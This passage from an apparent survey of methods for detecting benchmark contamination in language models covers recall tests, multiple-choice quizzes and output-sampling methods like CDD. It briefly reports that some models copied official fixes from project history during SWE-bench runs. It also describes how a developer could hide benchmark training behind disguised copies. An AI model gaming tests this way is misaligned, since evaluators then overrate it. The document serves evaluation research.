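This design is stronger than a test of one model on one benchmark. If MATH-500 problems were easy to predict, Llama should also have completed many of them, but it completed only 3 out of 500 when given 40% of the text. If the Qwen model were better at predicting mathematical text, it should also have beaten Llama on the new problems in LiveMathBench, but the two models did equally well. Qwen's exposure to MATH-500 explains both comparisons. The problem sets differ in style and difficulty, so the result would be less convincing if the gap were a few percentage points instead of dozens.

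The 80% column includes false positives. Llama completed 3 of the 30 AIME problems and Qwen completed 5, although neither model can have trained on them. Contest problems often end with stock phrases, such as a request to find m + n, and a model that has read enough contests can supply these. Given only 60% of the text, neither model completed any of the problems. An auditor should therefore first test openings of several lengths on the control items, then use the longest that produces few or no matches.

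Wu and colleagues also checked whether the continuation contained the right answer. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% and Llama 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, the figures were 2.0% and 1.0%. A model should rarely be able to answer a question whose end is missing from the prompt, and a program can check a number more easily than it can judge a near-exact match. However, small numbers can sometimes match by chance, as when Llama got one AIME 2025 problem right after faulty reasoning.

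To test whether exposure explained the strange effect of random rewards, the researchers repeated the reinforcement learning on new arithmetic problems they had generated. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random and wrong ones did not, which fits their explanation. However, the new problems were long sums with decimal answers, which differ from contest problems in more than novelty, so the experiment does not rule out other reasons for the effect.

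An auditor with a text-only API cannot copy this procedure exactly. Wu and colleagues ran open models without a chat format, so the models continued the text. With a commercial chat model, the auditor has to use prefill or, if the provider does not offer it, ask for the missing text in an ordinary message.

### Recalling the files and code behind a task

A model can recall a programming task's solution as well as its wording. Each task in SWE-bench Verified has an official fix that changes specific lines in one or more files of a public project. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic the project's name and the bug report, and asked which file the fix should change. The models saw no code or list of files. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it exactly matched the path of any file in the official fix.

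OpenAI's o3 did best, with 76%. Some bug reports give the answer away, so the researchers also calculated scores without the tasks whose descriptions contained file paths or import statements. On the remaining tasks, o3 scored

- 70% on SWE-bench Verified,
- 63% on other tasks from the original SWE-bench,
- 50% on more recent tasks from the same 12 projects, and
- 47% on tasks from seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy and PyTorch.

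A model that has trained on Django's source code can name the right file without having seen the task, just as a programmer who knows Django well can guess where it checks usernames. The 50% on recent tasks roughly indicates how often such knowledge is enough, so the 20-point gap between those tasks and SWE-bench Verified is more informative than the 70% itself. Other differences could account for part of the gap. Engineers chose the tasks in SWE-bench Verified partly for their clear descriptions, which should make the files easier to identify. Most of the recent tasks date from after the benchmark was put together but may predate some models' training cut-offs, so those models may have seen some of them. A larger project also gives the model more files to choose from, but the paper reports file counts and bug report lengths only for other comparison sets, not for the seven outside projects.

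Liang and colleagues then deleted the functions that the official fix changes, gave the model the rest of the file, the bug report and the functions' names, and asked it to write the missing functions. They measured the share of five-token sequences in the reply that also occurred in the fixed code. For Claude Opus 4, this share was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on recent tasks from the same projects and 13.9% on the outside projects.

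Most fixes change only part of a function, so a model could score well by recalling the old, faulty version. The researchers also measured whether replies were closer to the fixed code or the faulty code. On SWE-bench Verified, the Claude models' replies were closer to the fixed code, but only by a few percentage points. On the recent tasks, most models' replies were closer to the faulty code. This difference between the two sets of tasks is better evidence of exposure to the fixes than the high overlap, because familiarity with the old code cannot explain it.

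A last experiment resembles the partial-problem test. The models saw the lines just before each change in an official fix and had to continue from there. They exactly reproduced at least one change in 11.7% (o3-mini) to 31.6% (Claude Opus 4) of tasks. The paper reports no comparison with unseen tasks. Some changes are a single line, and one match was enough for a task to count, so an unknown part of these percentages must come from good guesses.

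### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best-known recall test of recent models is the audit that led OpenAI to abandon SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The audit used GPT-5 to search for the most revealing prompt. For each of the 500 tasks, GPT-5 received the identifier, description, official fix and hidden tests, then prompted GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns each. It could rewrite the system prompt, the user's message and the prefilled start of the reply, and it adapted its approach to what had worked so far.

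After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task the reply contained and graded the contamination on a scale from "none" to "strong". GPT-5, which asked the questions, had the answers and could have leaked them, so a second judge checked each strong case for leaks. People then reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published.

One of these concerns a bug in Django's login code, which queried the database even when it had no username to look up. The prompt gave GPT-5.2 the task's identifier and a phrase from the description, "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". The model named the right file, class and method, and proposed that the method stop early if `username is None or password is None`. The official fix adds exactly this condition. The username check is easy to infer from the prompt, so the evidence of contamination is mainly the password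 check, although a careful programmer might think of that too.

OpenAI describes the reply as the exact official fix, but GPT-5.2 put the new check at the very start of the method. The official fix puts it after a step that can fill in a missing username, so GPT-5.2's version would reject some valid users. The model apparently remembered or worked out the added code but not where it belonged.

The example from Claude Opus 4.5 has a different weakness. Opus quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy package, nearly word for word. The official fix deletes those lines, so they were in Astropy's public source code before the fix, and a model could know them without having seen the fix or the benchmark. Gemini's reply is much stronger evidence of contamination. Its prompt contained the task's identifier but no description of the bug, so the model had nothing from which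 to work out the fix and its line numbers.

The audit's other evidence comes from ordinary test runs, in which GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In a separate review, at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, such as tests that require a function name missing from the task description. A model that passes such a test may have learned the name in training, as GPT-5.2's written reasoning about `edit_only` suggests for one task. But it may also have guessed the name from the project's conventions, and OpenAI concedes that some models might do so in a similar case.

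In a test run, a model's fix can also match the official one for reasons other than training. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found that some bug reports in SWE-bench Verified describe the official fix, including the files to change. It also found that some models copied the fix from the project's version history, which was available in the test environment. An auditor who sees a matching fix should search the task description and the record of the run before attributing the match to training.

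OpenAI published examples but did not report how many of the 500 tasks received a "strong" grade for any model, so readers cannot tell whether contamination affected 1% of the benchmark or most of it. It also did not report what happens when GPT-5 questions a model about tasks the model cannot have seen. That comparison matters because fifteen turns on each of 500 tasks can produce 7,500 replies per model, some of which could match the answer by chance. GPT-5 also has the answer and can steer a model towards it without stating it. The second judge should catch obvious leaks, but nobody has shown how many subtle ones it misses.

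The audit therefore supports the claim that the models had seen some of the tasks or their fixes, and the evidence is strongest for Gemini. It does not support an estimate of how many they had seen, or measure score inflation. An auditor reusing the method can estimate its false positive rate by running the questioner and both judges on bug fixes from the same projects that are newer than the training cut-off.

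In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) used human experts instead of GPT-5 to probe models for leaked tasks. The experts split each bug report into pieces, from broad to specific, and revealed them to the model over several rounds, starting with the task's identifier and a few pieces. After each round, they checked whether the reply contained details they had not yet revealed. For every model tested, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the experts found what they considered clear evidence of leakage in more than 65% of the tasks, and in more than 18% the model recalled actual lines of the fix or details of the tests.

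The 18% figure is more useful than the 65%, which also counts tasks where the model recovered only the names of the affected files or the general logic of the repair. A model could produce both from knowledge of the project or ordinary skill. Chen and colleagues report no results on unseen tasks for this experiment either, so even the 18% includes an unknown number of lucky guesses.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in the outcome. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals look better than they are. (The same article applies the 59.4% to the whole benchmark, although that figure covers only the 138 difficult tasks.) But the audit implicated OpenAI's own model as well as its competitors', and anyone with API access can try the published prompts.

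### The weaker evidence on SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI ran the same procedure on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark it recommended as a replacement. It found some contamination, but the cases were much rarer and less serious, and no model reproduced a complete official fix. This comparison partly makes up for the missing control. If the questioner regularly leaked answers, or if the judges called every good guess contamination, there should have been many strong cases on SWE-bench Pro too. However, its tasks are longer and more complex, so their fixes are also harder to guess or reproduce in full. Without counts, we also can't tell how large the difference was.

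Later evidence suggests that SWE-bench Pro is contaminated. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) collects the footnotes that developers attach to their own scores. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it wrote that "labs have noted evidence of memorization" on the public tasks. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it reported that its memorization screens flagged a subset of problems in both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Neither footnote, as quoted, includes the number of problems affected.

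OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 for a different reason. It estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, for instance because the tests required details that the description left out. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) has since repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks and keeps models from looking up the fixes during a run, but it does not address exposure in training. The bug fixes were public before the developers trained the models, and the paper lists memorization as a remaining limitation. A recall test is still worth running on the new version, especially since the best systems now solve almost all of its tasks.

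### Completion without verbatim training

A word-for-word completion seems to prove that the model trained on that exact text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this by removing the text and training again:

1. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages.
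2. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document, gave the model 25 of them and recorded the cases in which it produced the other 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did this for about 152,000 sequences.
3. They deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the training data.
4. They trained a new model on what was left and repeated the test.

The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences. The researchers then used stricter filters. Even with the strictest, which deleted any passage that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a target sequence, about 1% of the completions remained.

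To find the causes, they searched the original training data for similar passages. Every surviving sequence they checked had near-duplicates that had escaped deletion because of small differences. Under the strictest filter, the survivors were mostly patterns that a model can continue without having seen them, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case in which a model had produced an unpredictable passage without similar text in its training data. The 40% applies only to sequences that a model had already memorized, which tend to exist in many slightly different copies, so it is not the chance that a model completes any unseen text. *Train Once, Answer All* repeated the experiment on another model and found that many of the memorized sequences were software licences and similar boilerplate.

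Near-duplicates and predictable patterns call for different responses from an auditor. A near-duplicate of a benchmark item still gives the model the item's content, so it counts as exposure. The auditor can claim that the model trained on the item's text or a close variant, but not that it trained on a particular source, such as the benchmark's own file.

Predictable text is a more serious problem because a model can complete it without having seen the item. Suppose a model's best guess is right for 90% of the tokens in a formulaic passage. If the guesses were independent, it would complete 25 tokens in a row about 7% of the time, since 0.9^25 ≈ 0.07. If its best guess were right for only half the tokens, the chance would fall to about 3 in 100 million. The true chances are higher because real guesses are not independent, and a model that recognizes a pattern will get the whole run right.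 A match on stock wording such as "Find the value of x" is therefore almost no evidence of exposure. An auditor should instead hide the parts of an item that nobody could derive from the rest, such as invented names, arbitrary numbers and odd turns of phrase.

Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could deliberately get a model to complete a text by training it on disguised copies instead of exact ones. They took recent texts, including a newspaper article and a blog post, that were too new for one family of models to have trained on and very unlikely to be in the other's training data. They made up to 2,000 altered versions of each text, for example by replacing tokens with random ones or switching letters between upper and lower case. Although these versions shared no long run of tokens with the original, models fine-tuned on them could complete the original text. Even a model with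 0.5 billion parameters succeeded when half the tokens had been replaced. Fine-tuning on short, overlapping chunks of the text mostly failed.

A dishonest developer could use this method to train on a benchmark and truthfully report that a search for shared token runs found nothing. A completion test could still reveal the exposure. When an auditor's completions conflict with a developer's overlap report, the report alone is not a good reason to dismiss the completions.

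### Failed completions

A model that fails to complete an item may still have trained on it. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on 33.6 billion tokens, or some 34 million documents if they averaged about 1,000 tokens each. It could complete the openings of about one in 220 of those documents. Larger models memorize more, and benchmark items often occur on many web pages, so the rate for a famous benchmark in a current model should be much higher, but an auditor can't know it in advance.

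The result also depends on how much of the item the auditor reveals. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B completed 40.2% of MATH-500 problems when given 80% of their text, but only 8.2% when given 40%. A short opening makes lucky guesses less likely but misses memorized items that the model would complete if given more text, which is another reason to try several cut points.

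Further training can leave a model unable to reproduce an item it once memorized, as the forgetting experiments in the first section showed. A provider's filters can also block a correct completion, and such refusals need separate treatment. Even when a model recalls an item, its copy may be inexact. GPT-4 produced near-exact copies of GSM8K questions, so an auditor who accepted only perfect matches would have missed an exposure that OpenAI itself had disclosed.

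## Quizzing the model on exact wording

A model that cannot reproduce an item may still recognize it, so some tests have the model pick the original item from among altered copies. Others hide a small part of the item and have the model fill it in. However, a model can sometimes pick or guess the original wording without having seen it.

### The Data Contamination Quiz

*Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) hides each original dataset item among variants that GPT-4 wrote by swapping in synonyms. In one item from XSum, a dataset of news summaries, a hotel chain "has announced it is investing £35m" in Edinburgh. In the variants, it "has revealed it is allocating" or "has declared it is investing" the same sum. The model under test sees the original and three variants as options A to D, and option E is "none of the provided options". The prompt names the dataset and split, as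 guided instruction does, and asks for a single letter. All four texts mean almost the same thing, so understanding them should not help the model choose.

A one-letter answer also contains little text for a provider's copyright filter to block. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 declined to complete a film review from the IMDB dataset but picked out the review's original wording in the quiz.

Language models tend to favour certain answer positions whatever the options contain. In a quiz on IMDB reviews that included only variants, GPT-4 chose option A 68 times in 100. If the originals had all been in position A, it could have scored 68% without recognizing any of them. Golchin and Surdeanu deal with this position bias in two rounds of quizzes:

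1. Draw 100 items and have GPT-4 write four variants of each.
2. In the first round, use variants for all of options A to D, and count how often the model chooses each position.
3. Mark the positions from A to D that the model chose less than a fifth of the time.
4. In the second round, put the originals in one of the marked positions and give the quiz again. Repeat for each marked position.
5. Take the highest score from the second round and correct it for chance.

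For example, in the first round on the training split of AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, GPT-4 chose A 29 times, E 71 times, and never B, C or D. When the originals replaced the variants in position B, GPT-4 chose B 88 times out of 100. It chose the originals 80 times when they were in position C and 75 times when they were in position D, so the highest estimate is 88%. As a check, Golchin and Surdeanu put a fresh set of variants in position B, and GPT-4 still never chose it.

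The chance correction assumes that the model recognizes some share κ of the originals. For the rest, it picks their position as often as it did in the first round, a rate called p_e. The observed score is then p_o = κ + (1 − κ) × p_e, which gives

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

This is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance. For AG News, p_e is zero, so κ is 0.88 and the correction changes nothing. On IMDB, GPT-3.5 chose the best position 16% of the time without the originals and 55% with them, so

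κ = (0.55 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16) ≈ 0.46

Golchin and Surdeanu report this result as a range from 46% to 55%. They call the corrected figure the minimum level of contamination and the raw score the maximum.

Position bias varies too much between models for an auditor to reuse one model's marked positions on another. In the first round on XSum, where E was the right answer, Llama 2 always chose A or C, while GPT-4 mostly chose A or E. In *MEGAVERSE*, Ahuja, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2 a similar quiz in many languages. They always put the original fourth because of earlier results on GPT models, but acknowledge that other models may have different biases.

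### A trial with known exposure

To test whether the estimates match the true level of exposure, Golchin and Surdeanu fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two datasets released in 2023, after the models' training cut-offs. MeetingBank contains meeting summaries, and AuTexTification contains texts for developing detectors of machine writing. The researchers then ran the quiz on samples of 100 items, in which all, half or none of the items came from the fine-tuning data.

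| Model | Dataset | 100% exposed | 50% exposed | 0% exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | MeetingBank | 86–87% | 46–49% | 0–3% |
| GPT-3.5 | AuTexTification | 66–70% | 45–48% | 0–5% |
| Llama 2 | MeetingBank | 84–85% | 46–48% | 0–2% |
| Llama 2 | AuTexTification | 73–74% | 44–47% | 0–2% |

The quiz was far more sensitive than completion with guided instruction, which found at most 1% of the items in any of these settings. But the quiz still missed 13% to 30% of the items when the model had trained on all of them, so its "maximum" is not an upper limit on exposure.

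The estimates for the half-exposed samples are less accurate than they look. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that GPT-3.5 picked out 35 of the 50 exposed originals from AuTexTification and 13 of the 50 unexposed ones. The total of 48 is close to the true 50 only because the 15 misses and 13 false positives nearly cancel out. Across the four half-exposed samples, the models picked 10% to 26% of the unexposed originals, compared with 2% to 5% in the samples with no exposed items. The reason for this difference is unclear, but it means that one correct answer is poor evidence that the item was exposed.

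The trial was also fairly easy because the models had trained on each item three times and, as in the fine-tuning experiment with guided instruction, the training was recent and its text included the names of the dataset and split.

OpenAI reported that about 25% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and about 21% of DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark, overlapped with GPT-4's training data. The quiz gave higher estimates, 56–57% for HumanEval and 43–44% for DROP, and Golchin and Surdeanu conclude that it detects exposure that OpenAI missed. This is plausible, since OpenAI searched only for matching strings of 50 characters, a method it says can produce both false positives and false negatives. But the quiz would also give higher figures if GPT-4 preferred the original wording for some reason other than having seen it in training.

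### DE-COP

*DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to copyrighted books. Claude 2.0 paraphrases a passage of about 128 tokens three times, and the model under test has to pick the original from the four versions, with no "none of these" option. To cancel position bias, the researchers present the options in all 24 orders and average the results, so a book with 30 passages takes 720 queries. They then compare the book's score with the scores of books published from 2023 onwards, which were too new for the models to have seen.

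On older books that the models had probably seen, ChatGPT answered 72% of the questions correctly and Claude 2.1 answered 73%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The 72% is the share of quiz questions that the models got right, although the paper's abstract calls it an accuracy for detecting suspect books. Claude 2.1's scores separated older from newer books with an AUC of 0.948. As with other comparisons by date, part of this separation could come from differences between older and newer writing.

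An auditor can adapt DE-COP by treating a benchmark as the book and its items as the passages. Pooling results across many passages is essential because single passages give weak evidence. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) applied DE-COP to 600 book passages one at a time, and the detection scores were only 58 to 63 out of 100.

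### TS-Guessing

Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, ask the model to fill a gap instead of choosing between versions. Their method, Testset Slot Guessing (TS-Guessing), has two forms. In one, the auditor hides a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, tells the model which option is correct, and asks it for the missing text. A model that knows the subject could work out a hidden right answer, but it should have much more trouble producing the exact wording of a wrong one. In the other, the auditor hides an important word in the question, such as "fortune" in a question about where fortune cookies originated, and asks the model to supply it.

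A model can sometimes infer a hidden wrong option from the other options. Deng and colleagues therefore removed questions with yes-or-no, true-or-false or mathematical options, and those in which any two options had a ROUGE-L similarity above 0.65. On the remaining MMLU questions, ChatGPT reproduced 52% of the hidden options exactly and GPT-4 reproduced 57%. Fine-tuning ChatGPT on the MMLU test set raised its rate to nearly 100%.

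The fine-tuning shows that the test responds to exposure, but not that exposure explains the original 52%. Showing that would require testing the models on similar questions they could not have seen, which the study did not do. Two smaller open models reproduced at most 1% of the MMLU options, but this is a weak control because most of the open models that Deng and colleagues tried tended to give the correct answer whatever the prompt asked for. ChatGPT and GPT-4 also scored no more than 2% on HellaSwag, but its options are sentence endings, which are harder to match word for word than a short MMLU option.

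An example from Deng and colleagues shows how hard it can be to rule out a guess. The question asks which option is not a nonstate actor that threatens the United States, and the correct answer is China. ChatGPT supplied the hidden wrong option, "Drug traffickers". Deng and colleagues argue that a model is unlikely to find the exact wording among so many possible wrong answers, but drug traffickers are an obvious example of such a threat, and a model could name them without having seen the question.

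In the missing-word test, four commercial models supplied 16% to 23% of the hidden words in TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. When the prompt included the web address of the item's source, the rates rose to between 25% and 42%. The address might help a model retrieve memorized text, but it might also make the words easier to guess by revealing the topic.

### The 72.5% figure for MMLU

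In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (March 2026), Reddy and Karmakar applied both forms of TS-Guessing to 513 MMLU questions, nine from each of the 57 subjects. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B, flagged 72.5% of the questions on average, and concluded that the models had memorized most of the sample.

The figure depends on a loose definition of a flag. A question counted if the model's guess had at least 50% token overlap with the hidden option, or if the model supplied the exact hidden word. The average rates for each measure were

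- 14.2% for reproducing the hidden option exactly,
- 45.8% for at least 50% overlap with it, and
- 47.4% for supplying the hidden word.

The study used no unseen questions as controls. It compared these rates with assumed chance levels of about 5% for partial overlap and 0.002% for the hidden word. The 0.002% figure is the chance of picking the right word at random from a vocabulary of about 50,000, but language models use the context to guess. The hidden word was also the longest in the question, often a technical term. Many people could fill the gap in "Plants convert sunlight into chemical energy through ____" without having seen the sentence before.

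Partial overlap is also easy to achieve. If one visible option is "an increase in demand", a model might well guess that another is "a decrease in demand". In some MMLU questions, the four options are the possible combinations of true and false for two statements, so any three of them reveal the fourth. Deng and colleagues had removed questions with predictable options, but Reddy and Karmakar tested all 513 questions they sampled.

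DeepSeek-R1's results may reflect a scoring problem. It never reproduced an option or a word exactly, but its guesses overlapped with 76.6% of the hidden options, the highest rate of any model. Reddy and Karmakar attribute this to "distributed memorization", in which a model stores the ideas in a question without the wording. A simpler explanation is that R1 wrote long replies that contained many of the right words but never matched exactly. In a separate test, it answered only 29.2% of MMLU questions correctly, barely better than guessing, while DeepSeek-V3 answered 67.7% correctly. When one model scores exactly zero on a task where the others score at least 50%, an auditor should read its raw replies before drawing conclusions.

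The 72.5% is therefore not an estimate of exposure. A web search in the same study found copies of only 13.8% of the questions under a stricter rule. Reddy and Karmakar take the gap as a sign of memorization that web searches miss, but a high false positive rate would produce the same gap. The exact matches are better evidence, although without controls nobody knows how many were good guesses.

In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) hid wrong options in three existing benchmarks and in new questions they had generated from textbooks on machine learning and finance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all correctly guessed far more of the hidden options in the existing benchmarks. They also guessed a few in the new questions, which the researchers think may follow predictable patterns.

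This comparison is more convincing than one with an assumed chance level, but the two groups of questions differ in style and difficulty. Gemini also wrote the new questions and Claude checked them, which may have helped both models guess the options. This help would make the gap smaller, so it does not explain the result.

### Whether the original gives itself away

The main objection to the quizzes is that the original may read more naturally than the variants. A model that replaces words with synonyms can produce slightly awkward text, so the tested model may pick the original without having memorized it. Golchin and Surdeanu asked three experts to rate the variants of 60 items. By majority vote, the experts rated 95% of them good for meaning and all of them good for sentence structure, but neither rating measures how natural the text sounds. The check with fresh variants in position B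 doesn't rule out this explanation either, because those variants were also machine-written.

The original may also stand out because the variants are all based on it. In the hotel example, two of the four options say "announced" and two say "investing", but only the original contains both words. A model could find it by choosing the option that has the most in common with the others, even if all four sounded equally natural.

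*Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) examines how well methods for detecting machine-written text also detect training data, and vice versa. This overlap is a problem in a quiz because a model that can spot machine writing can use that to eliminate the paraphrases. In DE-COP, the AUC for Claude 2.1 fell from 0.948 to 0.884 when ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases instead of Claude 2.0, which suggests that the choice of writer matters. Duarte and colleagues suspect that a model is slightly better at recognizing its own family's writing.

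Some evidence points against the objection. Ten people who took the DE-COP quiz found the original only 34% of the time. They did better on the newer books, whereas the models did better on the older ones. This suggests that the older originals were not obviously easier to spot, although people may miss cues that a model can use.

The trial by Golchin and Surdeanu provides more direct evidence. In the samples with no exposed items, the models picked the originals at most 5% of the time, even though the variants came from the same process. If the models could identify the originals by their natural wording alone, these scores should have been much higher.

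However, the quiz puts the originals in positions that the model tends to avoid. In the first round on MeetingBank, Llama 2 chose B only twice in 100 questions and never chose D. A mild preference for natural wording might not overcome such a strong bias, but it could matter more for a less biased model. AuTexTification was also an unusual choice for this purpose, since some of its original texts are machine-written. The low scores therefore show that the objection mattered little for two models from 2023, but newer models may be better at spotting machine writing.

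In *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026) gave the quiz to five models, using medical exam questions from 2023 to 2026 and variants written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each model's highest contamination estimate was between about 11% and 29%, which the researchers considered negligible. These figures are well above the 0–5% that Golchin and Surdeanu found for unexposed items. The models may have seen some of the older exams, which were available online, or the original Polish may have been recognizable even to a model that hadn't seen it.

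Gemma 4's range on the text-only questions was 0.03% to 16.67%, so position bias could explain its entire score. The chance correction cannot remove the effect of natural wording in the same way, because p_e comes from a quiz that contains no originals.

If the original wording is awkward, a model might instead prefer a smoother variant, and the quiz would underestimate exposure. This could affect translated benchmarks, which often sound unnatural. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 multilingual benchmarks and found that 56% of the dataset-language pairs were translations from English. Ahuja and colleagues found that estimates for the same dataset differed widely between languages, and suspect that poor variants were partly responsible.

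### Adding controls to the quiz

The most useful remedy is to give the model the same quiz on items newer than its training cut-off. These items should be matched like any other controls, and the same generator should write their variants with the same prompt. If the model picks out the new originals almost as often as those from the benchmark, the quiz provides little evidence of exposure. To test whether models trained on O'Reilly's technical books, *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) compares DE-COP scores for books that a model might have seen with scores for books published after its training.

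The auditor can improve the chance correction by replacing p_e with the share of new, unseen originals that the model picks. Suppose the model picks 55% of the benchmark originals and 30% of the new ones, with the original in the same position in both sets. The corrected estimate is (0.55 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.36. This assumes that unexposed benchmark originals are as easy to pick out as the new ones. For the Polish exams, the auditor could compare the 2023 questions with those from a session after each model's cut-off.

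New items may still differ from the benchmark in ways that are hard to see. To check, the auditor can give the original quiz to a model older than the benchmark. A model released in 2024 cannot have trained on a benchmark written in 2025, so if it often picks out the originals, their wording must distinguish them from the new items. This check works only if the benchmark's questions were also new, since an older model may have seen questions copied from earlier exams or websites.

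An older model may also do badly because it is less capable or ignores the instructions, so the auditor should give it the quiz on the new items too. Suppose the model under audit picks 60% of the benchmark originals and 20% of the new ones, and the older model picks 25% and 15%. The older model's gap of 10 percentage points suggests that the benchmark's wording is somewhat easier to spot. If both models respond to the wording in the same way, exposure could account for about 30 points of the audited model's 40-point gap.

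The auditor can also make the originals harder to spot. A model from a different family than the one under audit should write the variants. It could write one variant from the original and base the other two on that variant, so that the original is no longer the option most similar to the others. The controls are still necessary because some clues may remain.

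## Sampling the model's outputs for signs of memorization

An auditor can sample many outputs to look for signs that a model has trained on an item, without asking about the item's wording. The model may give nearly the same answer on every attempt, or correctly predict the next words of the item's text more often than it otherwise could. The main difficulty is that capable models also repeat themselves and predict text well on items they have never seen.

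### Counting near-identical answers

At temperatures above zero, a model that works out an answer for itself will usually word it differently each time. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization or Memorization*, reasoned that a model that has memorized an answer will keep returning to it. Their method, CDD (Contamination Detection via output Distribution), tests one item at a time:

1. Send the question at temperature 0 and keep the greedy answer.
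2. Send the same question 50 times at temperature 0.8.
3. Cut each answer to its first 100 tokens.
4. Count how many token insertions, deletions and replacements it takes to turn each sample into the greedy answer.
5. Calculate the share of samples that need few edits, meaning no more than 5% of the longest answer's length.

Dong and colleagues call this share the peakedness of the outputs. If the longest answer has 100 tokens, the limit is five edits. If 17 of the 50 samples fall within that limit, the peakedness is 17/50 = 0.34. CDD flags an item when its peakedness exceeds 0.01, so one close sample in 50 is enough, since it gives 0.02.

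Dong and colleagues left the official answer out of the calculation so that CDD could also detect training on a reworded item with a different solution. CDD therefore shows only that the model repeats itself, not that it repeats anything from the benchmark. An auditor should also check whether the repeated answer shares arbitrary details with the official solution, such as unusual variable names, which would be better evidence of exposure than the repetition.

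To test CDD, Dong and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about 7 billion parameters on the programming problems in HumanEval or the mathematics problems in GSM8K, up to 20 times over. Some training sets contained the original problems, and others contained reworded problems with different correct solutions. CDD's AUC was 0.761 for programming and 0.846 for mathematics. The AUCs of perplexity and Min-K% were at most 0.57 for programming and 0.70 for mathematics.

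### Short and settled answers

Dong and colleagues argue that memorization is the likeliest reason for a model to repeat a long answer. If each token has a probability of 0.95, the chance that a sample repeats all 100 tokens is

0.95^100 ≈ 0.006

But CDD takes 50 samples and flags an item if even one matches. The chance of at least one match is 1 − (1 − 0.006)^50 ≈ 0.26, so CDD would flag about a quarter of such items even if the model had never seen them. The true figure would be higher, because CDD also counts samples with up to five edits as matches.

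Shorter answers produce many more matches. For a 20-token answer, the chance of an exact repeat is 0.95^20 ≈ 0.36, so about 18 of the 50 samples would match the greedy answer. This gives a slightly higher peakedness than the 0.34 in the example above. On a multiple-choice benchmark, where the whole answer may be one letter, a confident model can reach the maximum peakedness of 1 on every question.

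A model can also give high probability to one way of writing a long answer. A strong model, like a strong programmer, may write a standard sorting function the same way every time. If the probability of each token in the greedy answer rises to 0.99, about 37% of 100-token samples will match that answer exactly.

When Dong and colleagues applied CDD to ChatGPT, they used a much stricter rule, which flagged a problem only if more than 20% of the samples matched exactly. This rule flagged 24% of HumanEval for the June 2023 version and 41% for the November 2023 version. They then gave the problems new function signatures and translated the descriptions into German, French and Chinese. The rule flagged 10% and 11% of these modified problems. It flagged none of 90 easy problems that the contest site CodeForces had published since May 2023, after the model's training cut-off.

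The results are consistent with memorization, but the controls were much harder for ChatGPT than the benchmark. ChatGPT solved 61% to 72% of the original HumanEval problems, 43% to 47% of the rewritten ones and only 6% to 8% of the CodeForces problems. A model that cannot solve a problem is likely to write something different on each attempt, so the CodeForces result is weak evidence of how often CDD flags answers to problems that the model can solve easily. Better controls would be new problems that the model solves about as often as the benchmark's, with answers of similar length.

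Dong and colleagues also use repetition to correct benchmark scores. They discard duplicate answers and any answer within two edits of the greedy one, then score the rest. In one experiment, 20 rounds of training on the test items raised a model's score from 21.9% to 93.0%, and the correction lowered it to 30.8%. The correction lowered the uncontaminated model's score by only one percentage point, but that model rarely solved the problems. If a model reliably solved the problems without memorization, the correction would discard many of its correct answers as repeats and could make its score too low.

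### CDD on small models

CDD can also miss exposure completely. In *No Memorization, No Detection*, Omer Sela tested it under 144 conditions on Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million and 410 million parameters. The training data contained zero, one, five or ten copies of test items from GSM8K, HumanEval or MATH. Sela also varied how many parameters the fine-tuning could change. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, while LoRA trains a much smaller set of added ones.

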